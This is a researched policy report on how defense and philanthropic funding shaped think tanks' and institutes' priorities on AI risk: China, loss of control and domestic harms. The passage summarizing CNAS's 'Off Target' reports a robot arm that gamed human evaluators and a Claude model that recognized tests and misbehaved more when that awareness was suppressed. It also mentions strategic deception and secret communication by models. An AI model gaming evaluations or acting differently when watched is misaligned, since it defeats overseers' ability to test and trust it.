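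*Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats some domestic problems as security problems. Its list of near-term threats includes AI-generated misinformation, which a foreign government could spread more easily in a country without rules on labeling or liability. This gives a security expert a reason to care about domestic regulation, but only for harms that an enemy can exploit, which would exclude a biased hiring algorithm.

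### The premises that decide the order

Whether rival states or loss of control should take priority depends mainly on estimates of how likely a rival is to develop advanced AI first, how likely the first developer is to lose control of it, and how bad a rival's victory would be compared with losing control.

Suppose an American expert gives China a 40 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as loss of control. If loss of control counts as 1 and has a 10 percent chance of happening whoever wins, the expected harm from a Chinese victory is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. The expected harm from loss of control is 0.10, so the rival ranks first. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20, and loss of control ranks first. The two harms are equal when that chance is about 17 percent. For an expert who thinks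 a Chinese victory would be a tenth as bad as loss of control, they are equal at about 4 percent.

Even an expert who ranks a rival's victory as the greatest risk may have no reason to favor racing. Suppose racing cut China's chance of winning from 40 to 20 percent but raised the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 percent. If losing control were twice as bad as a Chinese win, the expected harm would be the same with or without the race. Racing would help only if the winner used its lead to work on safety, and if that work made up for the risk added by haste.

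Experts in different fields can judge different parts of the ranking. A China specialist may have a good idea of what Beijing wants and how close it is to building superintelligence, but has no special knowledge of whether engineers could control it. A machine-learning researcher may be in the opposite position. How bad a rival's victory would be is partly a moral judgment, which neither expert's training settles. Where domestic harms rank also depends on whether superintelligence is coming soon. Two honest experts with no defense funding could therefore reach opposite rankings.

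## Philanthropic money for security-focused AI policy

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that worries about AI catastrophes, has paid for a large part of the AI policy research at American security think tanks. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. People from Georgetown's CSET, which the foundation paid to create, helped design the 2022 rules that cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. This suggests that the foundation's grantees don't simply take on its worries about accidents and loss of control.

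### The grants

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET in January 2019, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, which it described as general support for three years. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists it as the only donor above $10 million, and lists the contractors Leidos and Scale AI as giving between $15,000 and $199,999 each.

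RAND has received at least $42 million in seven gifts, all since Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's chief executive. Matheny could decide how to spend $32 million of this. The April 2023 gift of $5.5 million paid for a training program and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes another $10.5 million that October, partly for a new center on China studies. The China center also got a share of a smaller gift in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years, starting in September 2025, for Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous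 capabilities.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical knowledge to work for a time in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and got $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The main grants are:

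| Recipient | Gifts and grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million (2019), $8 million and $38.9 million (2021) | $101.9 million |
| RAND | $5.5 million and $10.5 million (2023), $5 million and $2.5 million (2024), $2.5 million and $10 million (2025), $6 million (undated) | $42.0 million |
| Horizon | $2.9 million (2022), $11.8 million (2023) | up to $14.7 million |
| CNAS | $5.1 million over three years | $5.1 million |

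The table leaves out smaller grants and a $10 million gift to RAND for research on biological threats.

These sums matter far more to CSET than to RAND. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025, of which the Air Force, the Army, the Pentagon's central offices and other national-security agencies supplied $184.9 million. Even if RAND had received all seven gifts that year, they would have totaled less than a quarter of what those agencies paid.

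### Why the foundation paid for a security think tank

Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to change how security officials thought about technology. It wrote on its grant page that these officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority". It argued that superiority does nothing to prevent AI accidents, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make arms races and hasty first strikes more likely.

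It took the argument from CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to seek superiority over its opponents, but he argued that superiority would not make the country secure, because the deterrence that can discourage an enemy from attacking does not prevent accidents. New military technology also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards, and complex systems interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Danzig thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less as time went on. He urged the Pentagon to plan for accidents, design systems that fail safely, and help its opponents keep control of their own systems through shared reporting, common emergency plans and treaties.

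The foundation helped spread this argument before citing it. According to its grant page, it paid for outreach about Danzig's report, and Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to CNAS for Danzig's work in 2017 and 2018. Still, people in the security establishment came to discuss the report, which warned that the military would lose control of its own technology. CNAS, a think tank with large gifts from arms makers, published it and says the speakers at the report's launch included a retired general who had been the military's second-highest officer, a DARPA office director and an IARPA program manager.

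Another precedent encouraged the foundation. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Ash Carter, who later sought closer ties with Silicon Valley as defense secretary, presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and helped draft their law to secure the weapons. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Private money had helped security experts make a rival's weapons safer, which is close to what Danzig recommended for AI.

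To be heard by security officials, CSET needed people they trusted. Matheny had run IARPA, and the foundation checked his reputation with leaders in defense and intelligence. The founding team included William Hannas, previously the CIA's main analyst of open-source information on Chinese science, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber planner. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and studied Chinese AI in Beijing. One of CSET's first goals was to track technology in countries that interested American policymakers.

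CSET also says it chooses research topics partly based on questions from policymakers. That makes its work useful, but officials who are preoccupied with China will mostly ask about China. A center that chooses topics this way could shift toward the security agenda even without funding from defense agencies.

The foundation's list of risks focused on other problems. It worried that CSET might provoke premature regulation of AI, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021. The foundation approved its $38.92 million grant five months later, so if it did reconsider, it decided to keep funding CSET.

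### Contractors and the foundation at CNAS

Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* reports a grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 over three years, or about $1.7 million a year, for AI policy alone. Contractors gave CNAS about $1.3 million a year for all subjects in 2019–2023. By this rough comparison, the foundation would have paid for more of CNAS's AI work than contractors did even if CNAS had spent all the contractor money on AI.

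The periods only partly overlap, and the contractor figure is also a minimum. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles tax filings, shows Good Ventures giving the center $3.45 million in 2023 and 2024, the most of any foundation it lists.

The result changes if security funding includes money from the Pentagon and the technology companies that sell to it. By that definition, CNAS received about $3.6 million in security funding in fiscal 2024, and would have had to spend almost half of it on AI to match the foundation. Nobody outside CNAS knows whether it did. Some of CSET's gift to CNAS that year probably also came originally from Open Philanthropy.

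Arms makers support CNAS, but the largest source of money for its work on AI may be philanthropic.

### Four ways the money can interact

A foundation's grant to a security think tank can affect the existing agenda in at least four ways:

- **Replacement:** the grant pays for work that defense agencies or contractors would otherwise have bought.
- **Correction:** it pays experts to study dangers that security funders neglect, such as accidents and arms races.
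- **Credibility:** it makes the security agenda more persuasive, because experts who don't depend on arms makers reach the same conclusions as those who do.
- **Absorption:** money intended for correction ends up supporting competition with China, because the grantee's staff or audience care more about that.

Several of these can happen at the same institution, and CSET's part in the export controls has elements of at least three.

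### From CSET to the export controls

CSET's researchers made the case for chip controls before the Biden administration adopted them. In one brief, they identified photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, as China's main weakness, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines. They argued that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States restricted exports together, China would have to import its best AI chips from America and its allies.

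Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan of CSET co-wrote reports calling for tighter controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. The National Security Commission on AI, where Matheny was a commissioner and Chris McGuire led research, also recommended controls. By 2021 all five men had joined the Biden administration. They and other CSET alumni were told as early as the transition to start work on controls for chip-making equipment.

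Their plan soon grew to cover AI chips. It relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States restrict goods made in other countries with American parts or know-how. Without the rule, a Taiwanese factory could have kept making advanced chips for Chinese customers. The Commerce Department issued the controls on October 7, 2022, with a presumption that it would refuse licenses for China. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to impose their own limits.

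Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. In October 2023, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had informed the next round of export controls, according to the Washington Examiner.

But the government was already moving toward export controls. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Dutch to hold back their best chipmaking machines. McGuire credits that administration with showing that the legal tools worked. Under President Biden, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan backed the new plan, Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in technological competition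 with China, and Republicans in Congress wanted even more. CSET gave the Biden administration people and a detailed plan, and the administration wanted both. Without CSET, the government would probably still have imposed some controls, though perhaps later or in a narrower form.

The final 2022 rules also went further than the CSET brief, which would have left China dependent on imported chips. The rules blocked the best of those too. According to Transformer, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, has since argued that Chinese systems should run on American chips so that China has less reason to make its own. His reasoning resembles the brief's, but he used it to defend selling chips.

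Almost all of CSET's money came from a foundation that feared accidents and arms races, yet CSET's researchers pressed for one of the toughest policies toward China in decades. Experts can evidently reach that position without money from defense agencies or arms makers. Some of the researchers may have reached it because of their careers in intelligence, but Buchanan was an academic.

Support for export controls doesn't show which risk a person ranks first. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want the United States far enough ahead to slow down for safety. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Buchanan said he had always worked both for American leadership over China and for technology that was "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes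 of AI Competition* that the company stresses export controls because it expects hardware to be America's advantage for the next several years.

It is unclear whether the controls served the foundation's purpose. They may have slowed Chinese development and given American companies more room for caution, but they also set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals, and they made cooperation on safety harder to imagine. The foundation had anticipated this sort of problem, writing in its account of its AI grants that it often couldn't tell whether achieving a goal would make the world safer or more dangerous. It calls this difficulty "sign uncertainty".

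It gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. The grant's expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If it also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40 percent chance of no effect, the expected value falls by half, to 40 − 20 = 20 units. If the chance of harm were as high as the chance of benefit, the grant would be worth nothing on average, however much influence it gained.

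Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that, unless superintelligence is close, the controls mainly shut American companies out of the biggest chip market and help Chinese chips take their place. The Trump administration reversed part of the policy in August 2025, when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December it announced that it would license the more powerful H200.

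### How the grants fit the four patterns

Replacement is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the grants. The best candidate is the China center at RAND, whose defense clients already buy a lot of research on war between great powers. RAND says it uses philanthropic money for questions too big, complex or new for its clients, a description that fits Canary better than it fits China studies. At CNAS, foundation money could replace some of the Pentagon's, since the Pentagon has said it will limit its ties with the think tank.

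Some grants are better evidence of correction. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on ways to prevent AI from causing a war by miscalculation. This is almost exactly what Danzig had asked for, but the grant was only $101,187, about a thousandth of what CSET received. Michèle Flournoy, the CNAS co-founder who had sought the UAE's money for a drone study, also worked with others on research the foundation funded into how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system will work as intended. That concern suits the military, which has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

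CSET does both corrective work and work framed around competition. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a workshop on AI that automates AI research, a subject that policymakers seldom discuss, though insiders often do. It also covers a study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military AI contracts and a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Toner, by then interim executive director, named four priorities for the next year, including the security and governance implications of the most advanced AI and "doubling down" on analysis of the American and Chinese technology industries.

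Philanthropic funders and security institutions can lend each other credibility. CSET could argue for chip controls without the suspicion that a think tank heavily funded by contractors attracts. RAND made worries about catastrophe more respectable in Congress. Jeff Alstott, the IARPA official who spoke at the launch of Danzig's report, later moved to RAND and testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's long record of defense work probably helped Alstott get that hearing, though Romney did not indicate what made the warnings persuasive.

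The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the case for absorption, arguing that officials who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to focus on China in particular around 2021 and 2022. However, it deals with American policy in general, not with these grants. The change was less abrupt at CSET, which studied China from the start, as Open Philanthropy knew when it approved the staff and goals. It would be more accurate to say that the foundation paid for expertise on China and hoped to get caution about racing as well. The mixture was similar at CNAS, where Open Philanthropy paid for a report on global computing power from a program that aims to strengthen American "technology statecraft".

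### Philanthropy that promotes competition

Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, the privately funded successor to the commission he chaired, shows that philanthropy need not counterbalance security funding. Its *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) revises the group's strategy for military competition. To prepare it, staff visited the front lines in Ukraine, met repeatedly with Taiwanese officials, ran war games with technologists and military planners, and held four summits with senior defense leaders. The strategy assumes that the future of warfare has already arrived and that allied armed forces must adapt. Danzig wrote for the same audience, but asked it to put some of the energy it spends on fighting enemies into preventing accidents.

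The two donors' motives overlap somewhat. Schmidt has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and his organization Schmidt Sciences is a small donor to CSET. But Schmidt's investments in military technology make his gifts hard to classify. A researcher who simply compared defense-funded experts with foundation-funded experts would put Schmidt's project and CSET in the same group.

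### Criticism of the grants

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) presented the grants as an effort to put extinction at the top of the agenda. It reported that Horizon fellows worked for the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's effort on AI legislation and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to Schmidt's and doubted that Congress would focus on AI long enough to address both kinds of risk.

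A spokesman for the foundation replied that many of its grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon said it neither took policy positions nor screened applicants for their beliefs. But a 2022 document that Politico found said the program would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that applicants did not need any particular worldview, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments. The program probably attracted more people who shared the foundation's concerns than an open government job would have, without requiring anyone to share them.

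In a series of letters in 2024, Republican Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy "from the inside" through staff whose salaries came from outside government. He named Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Politico had reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the CSET grants and most of the gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and that the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

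Cruz's complaint fits some cases better than others. Georgetown went on paying Buchanan while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month. Horizon can pay its fellows' salaries itself, which gives its donors a more direct role. Anthropic favors the chip controls, which hold back its Chinese rivals, but CSET's researchers had already argued for controls by the time the company opened in 2021, so they can hardly have designed the policy for its benefit. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer profit from the stake personally, but the charity will have more to give away if the company prospers.

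Critics also called the influence hidden. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The foundation publishes its grants, often with its reasons, which is more than contractors or most think tanks do. However, its spokesman would not tell Politico what it had spent on Horizon after the first grant. RAND's Alstott sent about 40 congressional staff members a proposal for licensing advanced AI and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the document wasn't final and that its own rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

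Critics on the left accused the same network of provoking China. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argued that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, had been key players in the export controls. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, saying that CSET seemed to have directed the controls. The Wire China's interviews support the claim that CSET's people mattered, but "directed" gives too little weight to Biden, Sullivan and the Trump administration's earlier measures.

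Some effective altruists accepted part of the criticism. In *Linkpost: Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal to the controls and found the increase in tension "fairly concerning", but rejected Jacobin's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains. The same participant thought the merits of the controls depended on how dangerous one believed AI to be. Others disputed whether Schmidt was a longtermist, since he seemed to regard AI much as earlier strategists had regarded the atomic bomb, as something America should build first.

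The critics quoted in Politico and Jacobin blamed the same grants for opposite reasons, and both had evidence. The foundation's money supported people who warned about extinction and people who worked to hold China back, and some did both. Neither activity does much to address discrimination or corporate power. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was for projects that reduce catastrophic risks. CSET studies AI's effects on workers, and its spokeswoman told Politico that some of its researchers emphasize harms that AI already causes. But its annual report describes the labor research as a matter of American "competitiveness and security". If security funders and this foundation both give domestic harms a low priority, adding the foundation's money corrects the balance between work on China and work on loss of control, but domestic harms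 get no more attention than before.

Coefficient Giving has also funded criticism of the race framing. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published a history of the framing that blames technology companies for much of it, and it also funds the journalism center where the article's author works. The article discloses both facts and names CSET and RAND among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's strategy of containing China. So at least one writer funded by the foundation could criticize its grantees in print, although the article criticizes the companies much more harshly.

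## What funded institutions published, and what changed when government priorities changed

In 2026 one program at CNAS published two reports on AI, three months apart. One warns that the US military may field AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the other is about the threat from Chinese AI. Three people commented on drafts of both. Both reports name Coefficient Giving as their funder, so a difference in named funders cannot explain why they rank the dangers differently.

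### Two reports from one think tank

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, argues that weak capabilities have so far limited what the military could do with AI, but that a lack of trust will soon be the limit. Further development makes an unreliable system better but may make a misaligned one worse. For example, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable.

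Testing may not reveal the problem. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like success to them. Newer models may also recognize tests. In some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it linked to this awareness.

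Withers, Kim and Chiu think war could bring out hidden misalignment, because enemies deliberately create untested conditions. Developers also tend to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces sometimes need to withhold information, deceive an enemy or use force. They concede that the worst misbehavior so far has come from contrived experiments, but they want agencies to run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, and to buy from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's.

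In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, argues that the most serious risks of Chinese AI come from China's political system. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so the Communist Party can use their models for war, hacking, censorship and espionage. Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, which could make other countries dependent on them and give criminals a tool with weak safeguards. According to the report, agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

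| | *Off Target* | *Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Military AI that pursues goals its operators did not intend | China's use of AI, and other countries' dependence on it |
| Treatment of the other danger | China's progress is a reason for urgency | Uncontrolled AI belongs to "a separate body of research" |
| First recommendation | Build expertise on alignment inside the government | Publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release |
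| Named funder | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving |

The reports differ less than the table suggests. *Off Target* never ranks misalignment above China as a threat. It calls the Pentagon's urgency "appropriate" and presents alignment as a way to win, because the advantage will go to whichever country can rely on its systems. Remler doesn't deny that AI could escape control, and discusses the danger in cases where weak Chinese safeguards make it worse.

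Remler also dislikes the "AI race" framing. He argues that asking who is ahead distracts officials from whether a Chinese model can already damage the United States. Analysts can therefore treat a rival state as the main concern without describing AI as a race.

The CNAS report harshly criticizes people whom its own funder, Coefficient Giving, supports, and it does not repeat the funder's worries about catastrophe. Remler says the AI safety community has treated loss of control as a technical problem and ignored geopolitics. He calls the idea of cooperating with Beijing on shared risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety for its own ends.

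Neither report contains much about domestic harms in the United States. *Off Target* uses "alignment" in the narrow sense of pursuing intended goals, and addresses the wider question of whether AI is good for society only in a footnote. *Red Lines* discusses surveillance and censorship by the Chinese government at length.

The writers' careers may explain part of the contrast. Kim had managed production of a textbook at the Center for AI Safety, and Chiu had worked for the Defense Department and the House committee on China. But both worked on the report about misalignment.

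The acknowledgments may also omit some funding. A spokesperson for CSIS, another think tank, told the Quincy Institute that CSIS names a report's funder when the money was given specifically for that report, but not when general funds covered it. If CNAS does the same, gifts from arms makers could still have helped pay for the editors and the office. And two reports that make a good contrast cannot show what CNAS usually publishes.

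Other institutions also write about more than one danger. The examples here are one publication from each since 2024, chosen because it covers the risks of military or very advanced AI in general rather than one country. A 2025 RAND paper on artificial general intelligence lists five problems for national security, including an enemy's sudden "wonder weapon" and AI systems that act on their own. Georgetown's CSET warned commanders the same year against trusting AI too much when making decisions. CSIS worked with Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier, to test how readily language models recommend escalation in a crisis.

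The Quincy Institute, which takes no money from arms makers, published a 2024 brief arguing that investors in new weapons companies were pushing the military to adopt AI too fast. It is the only one of the four mainly about who profits, which could reflect the institute's funding or its mission. The rule leaves out reports about China, so these examples can show only that institutions with defense money do publish on AI's failures, not how often they do.

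### Think tanks in the news about Ukraine

The Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023) compares many more institutions on a different subject, American weapons for Ukraine. Researchers counted how often articles about military support for Ukraine in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal mentioned any of 33 leading foreign policy think tanks from March 2022 to January 2023.

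Of the 27 think tanks with identifiable donors, 21 had money from the Pentagon or its contractors. Those 21 received 1,064 of the 1,247 mentions, or 85 percent. The six without defense money received 147, and think tanks that don't disclose their donors received the other 36.

The 85 percent is not far above what random choice would produce, because most of the 27 think tanks took defense money. A reporter who picked among them at random would have chosen a defense-funded one 78 percent of the time. Leaving out the think tanks with unknown donors raises the 85 percent to 88 percent.

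The gap is larger per institution. Think tanks with defense funding averaged about 51 mentions each, and the others about 25. But Human Rights Watch received 118 of the second group's 147 mentions, and the other five averaged about six each. On average, reporters cited the defense-funded institutions about twice as often as the others if Human Rights Watch counts as a think tank, and almost nine times as often if it doesn't.

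The study also sorts think tanks into only two groups. The Carnegie Endowment gets less than 1 percent of its money from contractors but counts as defense-funded. Moving Carnegie's 109 mentions to the other group would lower the 85 percent figure to 77 percent.

The researchers then read recent publications on the war from leading think tanks, and the last ten press mentions of each of the five that reporters cited most. Think tanks with substantial defense funding tended to support sending more weapons, and some of their scholars argued against a ceasefire. Carnegie's experts mostly explained Russian politics, and Human Rights Watch documented war crimes.

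The study supports this with many examples but no tally, so a reader cannot tell how strong the pattern is. The Quincy Institute writes that it found a "clear correlation" but did not try to establish causation. Human Rights Watch would presumably document war crimes whoever funded it. Reporters may call CSIS and the Atlantic Council because both employ many military experts, and contractors may donate to them for the same reason.

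Whether or not defense funding influenced what the institutions published, the press didn't disclose it in any of the mentions the researchers examined. Several outlets didn't mention that CSIS took money from munitions makers when they cited its study recommending a strategic munitions reserve.

The study also contains a small example of change over time. The Heritage Foundation was among the largest recipients of contractor money from 2014 to 2018, but later decided to refuse it. Its president has since said he is ready to confront "well-connected defense contractors". Comparing an institution before and after a change is better than comparing it with a rival, because its mission and many of its staff stay the same. But leaders who distrust contractors are likely both to refuse their money and to criticize them. A change imposed from outside the institution is more informative, and governments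 made several in 2025.

### Britain's AI Safety Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2023, planned to test advanced AI in four areas. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists them as misuse by criminals and other attackers, effects on society (including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to privacy), the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Matt Clifford, who had helped organize that year's international summit on AI safety, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the organizers saw bias and discrimination as "dimensions of safety".

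In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defense and foreign policy officials. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the interior ministry on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defense ministry's science laboratory.

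Ministers said that little had changed. Kyle told the press that the institute's work "won't change", and told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focussed on". The 2023 documents contradict this on the institute's remit, which included bias, but they don't show how much work on bias it had done. Ian Hogarth, who chaired it under both names, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, Kyle may have ended planned work on bias more than existing work.

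In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for instance through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. But the institute had the government's best technical team for testing advanced models, so moving this work elsewhere probably meant less scrutiny of bias in those models.

Loss of control remained a government concern. In the same letter, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore them. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the renamed institute's first grant fund, which offered researchers up to £200,000 each for work that included keeping highly capable systems under human control.

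The AI Security Institute's later work also mixes old and new topics. By late 2026 its website featured a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, a topic from the 2023 plan. It also featured a comparison of AI models' hacking skills, in which leading open models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

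The institute still covered misalignment under the "security" label. It also kept or added harms caused by criminals or foreign states, including domestic ones such as fraud and child abuse. It dropped discrimination, which often results from an ordinary company using a flawed system.

Critics saw a turn toward defense. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on AI and society, as one of the concerned experts. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) said the link with the defense laboratory showed that the government was turning to military uses of advanced AI, which carry their own security risks because attackers can exploit flaws in the models.

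Politics is a simpler explanation for the new name than defense money, because a minister who wanted growth and good relations with Washington had enough reason to choose it. Kyle said the change would help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy", and Fortune (2025) compared this with other calls that week to be less risk-averse about AI. US Vice President JD Vance had made one at a summit in Paris three days earlier. No defense agency or arms maker appears to have asked for the change.

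### The American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency. The institute tested advanced models and wrote guidance on making AI safe and trustworthy. In March 2025, under President Trump, the agency sent its outside research partners a revised agreement. Wired reported that the agency had removed mentions of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and had asked the partners to work on reducing "ideological bias".

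That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would test models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition.

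The American change went further than the British one. Both countries dropped fairness as a priority, but Lutnick also made the study of rival states an explicit task, while Kyle told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from". Misalignment became less prominent at the American center but did not disappear, since the center was also told to look for hidden malicious behavior in AI systems.

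The two CNAS reports imply different priorities for the center. *Off Target* recommends adding alignment to its focus areas, including whether models can deceive strategically or communicate in secret. Remler complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. The center has limited staff, so more work on alignment could mean less on Chinese models, or the reverse. Both reports accept that the center serves national security, and neither recommends that it resume work on fairness.

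### The Alan Turing Institute

Kyle had direct authority over the AI Security Institute because it was part of the government. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with its own trustees, but it depends heavily on public money. It had organized its research around health, the environment, and defense and security.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute, that defense and national security projects should form the core of the institute's work. Kyle also called for new leadership and indicated that the government might review the institute's long-term funding, a grant of £100 million over five years. In August some staff complained to the charity regulator, warning that the institute could collapse if it lost the money. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her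 resignation in September. The institute promised to greatly expand its defense work but kept its work on health and the environment.

This is the clearest case because a funder told a legally independent research institute what to study and hinted, unusually openly, at the consequences of refusing.

Even in this case, the letter is only part of the explanation. The institute was already restructuring and closing projects, including some on online safety, housing and health inequalities, and many of its staff had lost confidence in its managers. It also had an established defense program and a security research center. Kyle expanded this existing work, so people who had long worked on defense could do more of it without anyone having to change their views.

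### Minerva

The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative shows that security funding for a subject can end as quickly as it began. Defense Secretary Robert Gates started the program in 2008 to pay university social scientists for unclassified research on topics such as terrorism, political instability and how China develops military technology. In March 2025 the Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ended its funding for social science, including Minerva. It said it was canceling 91 studies on subjects such as migration, climate change and social trends. Hegseth wrote on social media that the department "does not do climate change crap". The Pentagon said the cancellations would save $30 million in the first year.

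Hegseth ended all of Minerva's research funding, including funding for work on rival states, which critics of defense funding might expect a military funder to prefer. The same department had considered Minerva's research useful to national security for 17 years. His decision fits the new administration's dislike of certain subjects, and of social science in general, better than it fits a military interest in exaggerating foreign threats.

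Minerva was not mainly an AI program, so its end reveals little about how AI risks were ranked. But it shows how much a field can depend on one funder's changing definition of security. Political scientists who had studied how governments collapse in unstable countries could apply to civilian foundations, but few foundations had replaced Pentagon money on that scale, and the National Science Foundation was cutting grants in the same year.

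### What the Pentagon now wants from AI

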